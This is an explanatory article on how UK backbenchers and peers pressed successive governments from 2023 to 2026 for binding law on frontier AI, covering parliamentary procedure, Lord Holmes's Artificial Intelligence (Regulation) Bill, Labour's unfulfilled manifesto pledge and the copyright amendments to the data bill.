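# Cross-party pressure in the UK Parliament for binding law on frontier AI, 2023–2026

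## How backbenchers and peers can press a government for a law

Since late 2023, members of the UK Parliament from most parties have pushed for a British law to bind the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these members are either backbenchers, who are MPs with no post as a minister or party spokesperson, or peers, who are unelected members of the House of Lords. They have no department to draft laws for them and little say over the parliamentary timetable, so they have focused on getting ministers to act. None of the governments in that time, led by Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, has introduced a bill devoted to the most powerful systems. But in October 2026, Burnham's government tabled a narrower clause on AI risks as an amendment to a cyber security bill.

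"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese, so a British duty on developers would fall mainly on firms with headquarters abroad. "Superintelligence", often shortened to ASI, means AI that would outperform humans across almost all intellectual tasks. It has no settled legal definition, and the drafters of each British proposal have written their own. "Binding regulation" means legal duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise to let a government test its models without breaking the law, but it could face a penalty for refusing if binding regulation required the tests.

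### Who controls the time

A bill needs hours of debate in both Houses, and the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Standing Order 14, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business*, gives government business precedence at every sitting, with a few exceptions. In each session (the parliamentary year), opposition parties get 20 days, backbenchers get 35 days for debates (at least 27 of them in the main chamber) and private members' bills get 13 Fridays. Ministers still have some control over this time because they choose the dates, according to PoliticsHome.

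MPs can vote to suspend this arrangement. They did so twice in 2019, taking over government time to pass two Acts designed to prevent a no-deal Brexit. But the governments of 2019 could not rely on a majority. Labour has had a large one since July 2024, so a similar revolt over AI would need a great many Labour MPs to vote against their whips.

The rules are looser in the Lords, which has no cap on the number of Fridays it can sit. The House of Lords Library counts 40 sitting Fridays in the 2024–26 session, compared with an average of 13 per session over the previous ten. But the Government Whips' Office still schedules the debates on peers' own bills.

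### Private members' bills

A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill: a first reading without debate, a second reading on the principle, detailed work in committee, a report stage and a third reading, and then the same again in the other House. Its chances of getting through them differ from a government bill's and depend heavily on how it is introduced.

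At the beginning of a session, backbench MPs can enter a lottery, called the ballot, for the chance to introduce a private member's bill. The 20 winners get priority on the Fridays set aside for these bills, and the top seven can normally expect a day's debate. Under the Ten Minute Rule, any MP can ask for leave to bring in a bill and speak for up to ten minutes, after which one opponent may reply. Much of the slot's appeal is that it follows Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when other members and the press are around. The MP needs only a title and a one-sentence description of the bill. UK Parliament's *Private Members' bills*, an official guide, describes Ten Minute Rule bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". An MP can also present a bill without making a speech. Peers hold their own ballot for 25 bills and can introduce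 others afterwards.

The following totals for the sessions from 2010–12 to 2023–24 add up the session-by-session figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*, which draw on House of Commons Library data.

| Route | Bills introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
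| House of Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |

Altogether, 110 of roughly 2,500 bills became law. The ballot's 38 per cent success rate overstates backbenchers' own influence, since some of the successes are "handout bills", which a government department drafts and gives to an MP drawn in the ballot because it has no time for them itself. The subjects tend to be narrow. By January 2026, eighteen months into the session, four private members' bills from the Commons had become law, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026). Two concerned dogs, one indemnities for the space industry, and one absent voting in Scotland and Wales.

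Opponents can usually block a bill without defeating it in a vote, and the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes how. Friday debates have no timetable, and by custom the Speaker does not limit the length of speeches, so one or two MPs can talk until the cut-off at 2.30pm. Supporters can end the debate with a closure motion, but at least 100 MPs must vote for it, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. After 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House has not reached. Any MP can stop one of these bills by objecting, and the objection often comes from the government.

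The government can also block bills that involve new public spending. The Commons must pass a money resolution before a committee can consider the spending clauses, and only a minister can propose one. A bill to create an AI regulator with staff and testing facilities would almost certainly need one.

Peers rarely talk bills out, so a determined peer can hope to get a bill that starts in the Lords through all its stages there. But an MP must then adopt it in the Commons, where it has no priority over bills already waiting. Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, the earliest of the attempts to legislate on AI, took this route.

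Members introduce bills that are unlikely to pass partly because the government may later take up the idea. In 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting", the taking of photographs under people's clothing, and ministers then brought in their own legislation. *Private members' bills*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, notes that backbench bills legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales in 1967, but that in recent decades members have more often used them to make a case and hope that ministers adopt it. A ban on upskirting was easy for ministers to adopt because it had wide public sympathy and would not offend any industry. Duties on frontier AI developers would be much harder for a government to adopt.

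### Amendments to government bills

A government bill has parliamentary time set aside for it, and anything members manage to add becomes law when the bill does. The addition has to fall within the bill's subject, so campaigners for an AI law must wait for a suitable bill or try to fit their proposal into a less suitable one. In the Commons, the Speaker selects which amendments MPs debate, and a government with a majority can vote them down. In the Lords, peers can debate every amendment, and no party has a majority.

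Governments often lose votes in the Lords. Peers defeated ministers 129 times in the 2021–22 session and 114 times in the one before, by PoliticsHome's count. These totals are a poor guide to how often peers change the law, because an amended bill goes back to the Commons, where MPs can strike the amendment out. The two Houses then pass the text back and forth, a process members call ping-pong, until one side gives way or they agree a compromise. On 4 September 2025 MPs removed all four changes that peers had made to a bill on hereditary peers, the first of them by 336 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025).

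Peers' bargaining power comes from their ability to delay bills. They cannot block a government bill for ever, because the Parliament Acts let MPs override them by passing the same bill in two successive sessions. But a minister who wants a bill passed quickly may prefer a concession to further delay. On 20 April 2026, nine days before the session closed, peers were still insisting on changes to a schools bill. The division record in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) shows that they voted by 284 to 158 for a two-year limit on a power to alter Acts of Parliament through regulations.

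### Debates, committees and letters

The remaining tools can make a minister respond but not act. A cross-party committee of backbenchers chooses the subjects for debate on backbench days, and a minister replies in the chamber. If MPs pass a motion calling for a law after such a debate, the government may ignore it. Peers can table questions and short debates to similar effect. On 16 July 2026, four days before Starmer left office, a minister answered a Lords question on AI legislation by discussing the government's planned "regulation for growth" bill and the work of its AI testing institute, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Such exchanges put a position on the record that members can quote later.

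Select committees, small cross-party groups that examine a department or a theme, can keep up pressure for longer. They call witnesses, take written evidence and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies within about two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

Open letters and sign-on statements have no standing in parliamentary procedure, but they show ministers how much support a demand has, including within their own party. An MP who presents a bill can list at most eleven supporters, whereas a statement can gather hundreds of names from both Houses. Signing takes little effort, though, so a hundred signatures from MPs do not guarantee that a hundred MPs will stay in London on a Friday for a closure vote.

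### Why bills die

A Parliament lasts from one general election to the next, for up to five years, and is divided into sessions of usually about a year. The government decides when a session ends. A bill that has not completed every stage by then falls, unless it is a government bill and the House agrees to carry it over. Private members' bills cannot be carried over, so their sponsors must start again at first reading, with a new place in the queue. At a general election, all unfinished bills fall, including the government's.

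The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, on assisted dying, shows that a bill can fail despite majority support in the Commons. Its sponsor, the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater, had come first in the ballot. MPs approved the principle by 330 votes to 275 in November 2024 and passed the bill the following June. In the Lords, members tabled more than 1,200 amendments. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* reports that peers had not finished the committee stage after 14 days, and that the bill fell when the session ended. That session had lasted nearly 22 months, far longer than usual. No AI bill has received nearly as much parliamentary attention.

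The present session opened on 13 May 2026 with a King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills. A government does not have to introduce the bills it announces. A promise to legislate, such as the one Labour made in 2024 about the most powerful AI models, lapses less visibly than a bill does.

### British AI policy in 2023

When the campaign for an AI law began, Rishi Sunak's government had deliberately chosen not to introduce one. Its March 2023 white paper, a formal statement of policy called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines or data protection, would apply them within their own fields. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to have regard to them later, when parliamentary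 time allowed.

Regulators still had no such duty in June 2026, when a peer again asked for "a relatively short piece of legislation" to create it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The duty would not have settled how to regulate frontier AI, because sector regulators deal with uses of AI, such as a diagnostic tool or a credit decision. None of them had the job of checking a general-purpose model before its release, and a duty to consider five principles would not have given them the power to block its release.

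Sunak relied on diplomacy and voluntary testing for the frontier companies. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Sunak also turned an existing government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do that testing for Britain.

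Ministers created AISI inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament. This let it start quickly and hire technical staff, but it had no legal power to demand access to a model or to delay a release if it found something alarming, so it relied on what companies chose to share. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but did not change its legal position. Much of the later argument in Parliament is about whether this arrangement is good enough.

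### Three governments and a reorganisation

| Prime minister | In office | Responsible for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | October 2022 to July 2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), from February 2023 |
| Keir Starmer (Labour) | July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham (Labour) | From 20 July 2026 | Mainly the Cabinet Office, with a minister shared with the business department |

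Sunak lost office at a general election, and the bills then before Parliament fell. Starmer resigned as Labour leader in June 2026 after heavy losses in local elections, and Burnham, until then mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced him without a contest, according to The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK's ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026). This handover involved no general election, so the parliamentary session and the bills in it continued. The next general election is not due until 2029.

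Within days Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, would lead overall strategy. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Liz Kendall, who had led DSIT, left the government.

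Campaigners for a law now had a minister with a seat at the cabinet table and AISI closer to the prime minister, but they had lost DSIT, the department that would have drafted an AI bill. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, defended the change in the Lords, arguing that government should not treat science and technology "as an isolated issue". Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, reported warnings that legislation could stall with responsibilities split across three departments, while supporters hoped for better coordinated policy in time. In early August the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still writing to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

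## Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no AI bill. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee highlighted the omission, according to *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023), a post on Data Protection Report, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November, three weeks after the Bletchley summit. His announcement, *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, says he had come near the top of the ballot for such bills. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell at the general election before MPs had considered it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, under Labour.

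The bill covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to software that screens job applications, and does not mention frontier models. But in debating it, the Labour and Conservative front benches both had to state their positions on binding rules for frontier developers.

### The bill clause by clause

Clause 1 requires the secretary of state to create a public body, the AI Authority. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* gives it eleven functions. The Authority would make sure that other regulators take account of AI and do so consistently, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and coordinate a review of the laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection. It would also monitor AI risks across the economy, accredit independent auditors, help companies test new products, inform the public and promote compatibility with foreign rules.

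Holmes told the Lords that he did not want a "huge, cumbersome regulator". He gave the example of a job applicant wrongly left off a shortlist by an AI system, with nowhere obvious to complain. The Authority could have identified that gap, but the bill gave it no power to hear the complaint or to order another regulator to hear it.

Clause 2 lists the principles that the Authority must have regard to, starting with the five from the government's white paper, such as safety and fairness. Businesses should also be open about their use of AI and test it thoroughly. AI should comply with equality law and meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits. Although the principles describe how businesses should behave, the duty falls only on the Authority, so a company that tested its model badly would not have broken clause 2.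 The bill does not put a similar duty on existing regulators, although Sunak's ministers planned to do so eventually.

Clause 3 would require the Authority to work with other regulators on "regulatory sandboxes", which let businesses test new products on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision. British financial regulators pioneered the idea in 2016, and Holmes said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it.

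Clause 4 would require ministers to make regulations under which every business that develops, deploys or uses AI must designate an AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias, and that its data are unbiased as far as reasonably practicable. The clause would also add AI to the matters that companies quoted on a stock exchange cover in their annual strategic reports, including the officer's name and activities. Holmes described the officer as a role and said that a start-up would not need to employ someone solely to fill it.

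Clause 5 contains the most demanding duties, again through regulations that ministers would have to make:

- Anyone involved in training AI must give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used. They must also assure it that they have informed consent and comply with copyright.
- Anyone supplying a product or service that involves AI must give customers health warnings, labels and a chance to refuse consent in advance.
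- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must let accredited auditors examine its processes and systems.

Holmes, who had met 25 organisations from the creative industries, told peers that artists wanted to take part in AI on terms that were "consented, negotiated, paid-for". His bill, however, would allow ministers to treat consent as given unless the rights holder opts out, and it does not require payment. Lord Freyberg said in the debate that visual artists would have welcomed a specific clause on remuneration.

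Clause 6 requires the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill", arguing that people would not trust AI if nobody had asked them about it.

Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data with processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions in pursuit of an objective. It expressly includes generative AI. Holmes said he had deliberately made the definition broad. It covers the most capable model in the world and, arguably, an email spam filter. No clause distinguishes between them by computing power, capability, cost or number of users.

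Under clause 8, regulations that set up the Authority, change its principles or create offences, fees or fines would need the approval of both Houses. Other regulations would stand unless either House voted to annul them. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but cannot normally amend them. Under clause 9, the Act would apply across the UK and come into force on the day it passed, but ministers would have no deadline for making the regulations, so a government that disliked the Act could have taken years to make them.

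### What a frontier developer would have had to do

Suppose a company in London trains a frontier model on web text and sells access to it, and ministers have made all the regulations the bill requires.

| Stage | The company's duties under the bill |
|---|---|
| Before training | None. It needs no licence and does not have to notify anyone, however large the training run |
| Gathering data | Record all third-party data and intellectual property for the Authority, and assure it of consent and copyright compliance |
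| Day-to-day running | Have an AI officer, and open its processes and systems to accredited auditors |
| Before release | None. It does not have to run safety tests, give the government access to the model or wait for approval |
| Sale to customers | Provide warnings and labels, and a chance to refuse consent |
| After a dangerous failure | None. It does not have to report the incident, and the Authority cannot order it to withdraw the model |

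The data record would have been a serious burden. A developer that had copied much of the public web would have had to list what it took and vouch that the owners had consented, unless ministers chose the opt-out version. This would have helped authors and photographers, but it has little bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The audit duty comes closest to a check on frontier safety. Ministers might have written regulations under which auditors examined a model's dangerous capabilities, but the bill did not require them to, and auditors could not have stopped a release, whatever they found. A sympathetic minister could also have used clause 1 to add frontier model testing to the Authority's functions. The Authority would still have lacked the legal power to demand a model from an unwilling company, which is much the same position as AISI's.

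Nearly all frontier developers train their models abroad, and the bill does not say whether its duties on training would apply to them. A British bakery that used a chatbot to answer customers' emails, however, would have had to appoint an AI officer and admit auditors.

Holmes meant the bill to cover AI generally. He told the Lords that the Bletchley summit had "understandably" focused on safety, and that it was time to deal with all the other ways AI was already affecting people's lives. His three examples of people AI might harm were a rejected job applicant, a rejected borrower and a patient waiting for a liver transplant.

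### Criticism of the design

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much law-making power bills give to ministers, reported on the bill three weeks after its introduction. Its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) noted that the bill gives the Authority oversight of "relevant regulators" without saying which ones. It also pointed out that ministers could rewrite all eleven of the Authority's functions and all fourteen of its principles, redefine a sandbox, or dissolve the Authority. The committee drew the House's attention to these "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill", but acknowledged that backbenchers lack the help of the government's professional drafters.

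Ministers would have had to consult before abolishing the Authority, and both Houses would have had to approve. This would have been a modest safeguard, since a government usually has a majority in the Commons and the Lords very rarely reject regulations. Holmes's bill would have let a government that did not want an AI regulator design the Authority and later ask Parliament to abolish it.

Commercial lawyers focused on how little the bill settled. The Norton Rose Fulbright post called it "simply a framework" for more detailed regulations. Lewis Silkin's *Could an Artificial Intelligence Bill become reality* (2023) observed that the eight-page bill did not contain much. Brown (2023), in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, contrasted the proposed Authority with the white paper's plan not to create a new regulator.

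The bill's lack of detail probably helped it in the Lords. Peers concerned about copyright, hospitals, schools or human extinction could all support it because it left the specifics of each issue to later regulations.

### The second reading debate

The Lords debated the principle of the bill for more than two hours on Friday 22 March 2024. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) lists 20 speakers, including Holmes and the minister.

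| Group | Speakers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9 | Holmes and four backbenchers in favour; three backbenchers against a new authority, or against one now; the minister opposed |
| Crossbench | 5 | Four in favour; one glad of the bill but doubtful that rules can control AI systems |
| Labour | 3 | Two backbenchers in favour; the front bench backed the principles only |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | Front bench in favour, but wanted more |
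| Ulster Unionist | 1 | In favour, and wanted the government to take the bill over |
| Bishops | 1 | Supported the bill's ambitions |

IAPP's *Proposed UK AI Regulation Bill receives second reading in House of Lords* reported support from more than 20 peers, but that figure is too high. About 14 speakers other than Holmes favoured the bill or its aims, some with reservations.

All the outright opposition to an AI Authority came from Holmes's own party. Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had just published a report on large language models, said she could not support the bill because she disagreed with the idea of such a body. She worried that extensive rules would entrench the biggest technology firms. She also thought "existential sci-fi scenarios" had narrowed the debate about safety, though she wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models.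 Lord Vaizey, a former technology minister, thought the government had the right approach and that AI could proceed largely through self-regulation, as the internet's technical standards had. Lord Ranger did not believe any single authority could manage the technology, and he objected to health warnings on AI products.

Other Conservatives disagreed. Lord Young called the bill a "heroic first shot" at legislation the government expected to need one day. He had searched the white paper for a list of Britain's regulators and what each covers, but found none. He wanted to save the clause requiring a search for gaps in regulation, even if the rest of the bill failed.

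Most speakers talked about current uses of AI. Baroness Finlay, a doctor, discussed diagnostic software and unproven apps for detecting skin cancer. Lord Freyberg cited a survey of 1,000 artists and their representatives in which 74 per cent worried about AI companies training on their work. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, liked the bill's simplicity and suggested that self-regulation with an independent regulator might work better than a large statutory body.

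Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, said the most about frontier AI. He quoted a statement from a recent meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing, which called for governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds". The bill he was supporting included neither a register nor a threshold. Fairfax also reported a suspicion that ministers were holding back from regulation to avoid upsetting the leading companies while AISI was gaining access to their models. He offered no evidence, though AISI did depend on the companies' cooperation. Viscount Chandos, a Labour backbencher, found Sunak's position incoherent because the prime minister described AI as an existential threat and then said no new regulator was needed.

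### What the front benches said

Baroness Twycross spoke for Labour, largely from notes by her absent colleague Lord Leong. She said that self-regulation was not enough and that a Labour government would "act decisively and not delay". Labour would also require "safety reports from the companies developing frontier AI", which Holmes's bill did not. She was more guarded about the bill itself, saying that Labour supported its principles but remained "open-minded on the current situation and solution". This left the party free to reject an AI Authority once in power.

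Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, wished the bill well without any such reservation, though he doubted the government would adopt it. He especially liked the search for regulatory gaps, the AI officers and the duty to disclose training data. But he wanted a much larger system, with rules scaled to risk across the whole economy, extra rules for sectors such as finance, and common standards for risk assessment and audit. He also asked for a public register of automated decisions by public bodies and explicit law on live facial recognition.

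Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister who answered for the government, argued in March 2024 that it was too early to legislate. He said existing regulators could act at once within their own fields, and the government was giving them £10 million to build their expertise. He argued that a coordinating team inside DSIT could do the work of the proposed Authority without a statute. He also said that AI officers might burden businesses out of proportion to the risk, and that mandatory labelling was premature because no labelling technology had yet proved feasible at scale. Camrose later supported a campaign statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

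He conceded that the developers of the most capable AI systems might need additional binding rules. The government also accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on these systems "once the understanding of risks" had matured, and it would publish an update on its thinking later in the year. His objection was therefore mainly about timing, but he did not say how to judge when that understanding would be mature enough.

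In reply, Holmes agreed that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, but said that a well-designed law would attract investment. Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, had asked which bodies counted as "relevant regulators". Holmes admitted the phrase was doing "some quite heavy lifting" and said he meant all the economic regulators, and any other regulator in a sector where companies develop or use AI. He compared the government's approach to a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do nowt". Camrose had often said that a time to legislate would come, and Holmes proposed that day as the time. The House gave the bill its second reading without a vote.

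### Through the Lords and lost at the election

The bill never had a detailed examination. No peer tabled an amendment, so on 24 April 2024 the House agreed to skip the committee stage, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* records. This saved time but left the delegated powers committee's complaints unanswered and "relevant regulators" undefined. None of the improvements peers had suggested at second reading reached the text, including Baroness Kidron's call for the principles to cover children's rights and employment.

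Lord Leong spoke for Labour again at third reading on 10 May. He warned that the most powerful models, if left unchecked, could undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons, and said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*). He also said that the purpose, form and extent of regulation needed further debate, and he did not commit Labour to enacting Holmes's bill.

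Holmes now criticised the outcome of Bletchley more directly, saying it was strange to follow a successful summit with only a voluntary code. He warned that without a British law, businesses looking for certainty would follow the EU's AI Act. Camrose replied that the government did not support the bill, though it did not rule out legislating in future. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain had lost the lead Sunak had taken in 2023. Camrose pointed to the AI summit in Seoul, which Britain was about to co-host.

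The Lords then passed the bill and sent it to the Commons. No MP took it through first reading there, and Parliament's record, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), still gives its current location as the House of Lords. Sunak called a general election twelve days after the Lords' third reading, and the bill fell when that Parliament ended.

### The second version, 2025

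Labour won the election, but by the following spring it had not introduced the binding regulation that Leong had called urgent. Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025.

The new bill was essentially the same as the old one. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025) describes the same Authority, with the same work on risk, sandboxes, auditors and international rules, and the same power for ministers to change its functions or dissolve it. Holmes therefore kept the ministerial power, which was the feature the delegated powers committee had criticised most.

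In February, Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) had also made a new case for the bill by matching harms that AI was already causing to the clauses that might address them. One passage drew on research into AI-enabled influence operations around the 2024 elections and proposed the Authority, its principles and public engagement as remedies. None of these would directly stop or punish someone who spread a fake video of a candidate. The Authority might have identified a gap in the law, but Parliament would still have had to legislate to close it.

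This time the bill got no further than its first reading, the last stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). Holmes had introduced it almost eight months into the session, which probably put it behind other peers' bills in the queue for a Friday debate. Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) described the relaunch as a sign that discussion of AI regulation was gathering momentum, but Labour ministers never had to answer the bill at a second reading, as Camrose had with the first version. The bill fell when the session closed at the end of April 2026. Parliament's pages for the first two versions do not mention a third, so it is unclear whether Holmes has introduced the bill again in the session that opened that May.

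### Other members' AI bills

Other backbenchers introduced bills on AI between 2023 and 2025, mostly with narrower aims. In May 2023, six months before Lord Holmes introduced his bill, the Labour MP Mick Whitley used the Ten Minute Rule to propose a bill that would have strengthened the rights of workers and trade unions when employers use AI to manage staff. In September 2024 Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill that would have required public authorities to assess the effects of automated decision-making systems before using them and to publish information about them. Neither bill became law, and neither would have regulated the training or release of frontier models.

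Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had more success with a bill introduced the same month to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes without the subject's consent. It did not pass either, but ministers added an offence of creating such images to a government bill on data, which became law in 2025. Her proposal targeted the individuals who make the images and did not require a new regulator or impose duties on AI developers.

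## The frontier AI bill that Labour promised

Lord Leong told peers that a Labour government would "urgently" introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a month later the party put a version of that promise in its manifesto. Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. For much of the next two years, ministers said they intended to legislate, but they never introduced a bill.

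### The manifesto pledge

Labour made the pledge in half a sentence of *Kickstart economic growth*, its manifesto's chapter on the economy. The party said it would make AI safe to develop and use through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half of the sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament passed in 2025.

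Labour's manifesto proposed to regulate only a few very large firms, whereas Lord Holmes's bill would have covered even small businesses that used AI. But the manifesto did not define the "most powerful" models, name a regulator, set a date or describe any duties.

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election, said that Labour would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* similarly reports that Labour would leave the existing voluntary codes unchanged but make sure that companies followed them, and would require frontier developers to release their safety data.

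### The King's Speech of July 2024

Kyle became secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. On 17 July the King read out the new government's programme and said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models.

This wording was weaker than that used for other measures. For example, the King said that a bill on a football regulator "will be introduced". The official text, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the name of each planned bill in square brackets after the relevant sentence. The sentence before the one on AI ends with "Employment Rights Bill", but no bill name follows the AI sentence.

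The government's background notes did not list an AI bill either. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) describes this omission as odd, since the notes did list data protection and cyber security laws that the King had not mentioned. Harbottle & Lewis's *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* names these as the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Members of both Houses later tried to use the two bills to regulate AI, partly because they had no AI bill to amend.

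Labour had promised a narrower bill than many observers had expected. Euronews (2024) reported widespread predictions of a bill resembling the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems across the economy and sorts them by risk.

### What the bill was meant to contain

Ministers described the bill only in outline. In October 2024 an MP asked in a written question when Kyle would consult on an AI bill. Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, replied that the law would place "targeted requirements" on companies developing the most powerful systems. Her answer, available on Parallel Parliament, also said it would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "strengthen the role" of AISI.

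Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They agreed to assess their frontier models for severe risks, to publish the thresholds at which they would consider those risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so a law that only made the commitments binding would have held each company to its own standard, unless ministers also gave someone the power to set a common one. Clark's answer did not address this.

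AISI's future was also unclear. Hersey (2024), in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*, noted that Clark had not named a bill and had apparently stepped back from earlier promises to establish the institute by Act of Parliament. But three weeks later, on 6 November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

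Establishing AISI in law would have made it harder for a later government to abolish, but the institute would also have needed a legal power of access to test unwilling companies' models.

### From "shortly" to "if at all"

In her October answer, Clark promised "a full public consultation shortly". She had already corrected herself once on timing. Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) reports that, at Labour's September 2024 conference, Clark said she was bringing forward legislation to clarify how developers may use copyrighted material to train AI, and suggested that a consultation could begin in October. She later said the government was holding round-table meetings on the subject.

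Over the following months ministers repeated the commitment without giving a date for the consultation. In November an MP asked what part legislation would play in building a market for AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as claimed. Clark answered that the government remained focused on its intention to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament. In January 2025 another MP asked whether Kyle would bring forward proposals on safety and responsible development. Clark again cited the manifesto and the "handful of companies", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the answer.

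Kyle told Parliament on 3 February 2025 that the government would deliver the manifesto commitment through "highly targeted legislation", which would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen AISI. He made the statement in writing, as part of an announcement mainly about a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Later that month he told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic.

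By the end of February, the Guardian had reported that ministers were delaying the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) said that the bill was originally expected by the end of 2024, and was now expected in summer 2025 "if at all". Lord Holmes, who reintroduced his own bill in early March, complained that the government seemed to have "changed tack" and sided with the United States and the big technology companies.

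### Baroness Kidron and the data bill

Peers were meanwhile trying to use another government bill to put legal duties on AI developers. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had appeared under a different name in the 2024 background notes, began in the Lords in October 2024. Much of it dealt with digital identity checks, sharing customer data and changes to data protection law, but Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, saw a chance to add rules on copyright.

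Frontier developers train their models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Writers and musicians often cannot tell whether a company has used their work, which makes it hard for them to demand payment or sue. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on the problem. Its preferred option would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, with some transparency about what they used. When an MP asked in January what transparency obligations the government planned for generative AI developers, Clark pointed to this consultation, according to Parallel Parliament.

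Kidron wanted transparency in law sooner. Her first set of amendments would have required operators of web crawlers (programs that collect material from websites) and general-purpose AI models to comply with British copyright law if they served the British market, wherever they were based. These operators would also have had to disclose which crawlers they used and what material they had gathered. The Lords added the amendments on 28 January 2025, and MPs removed them in committee.

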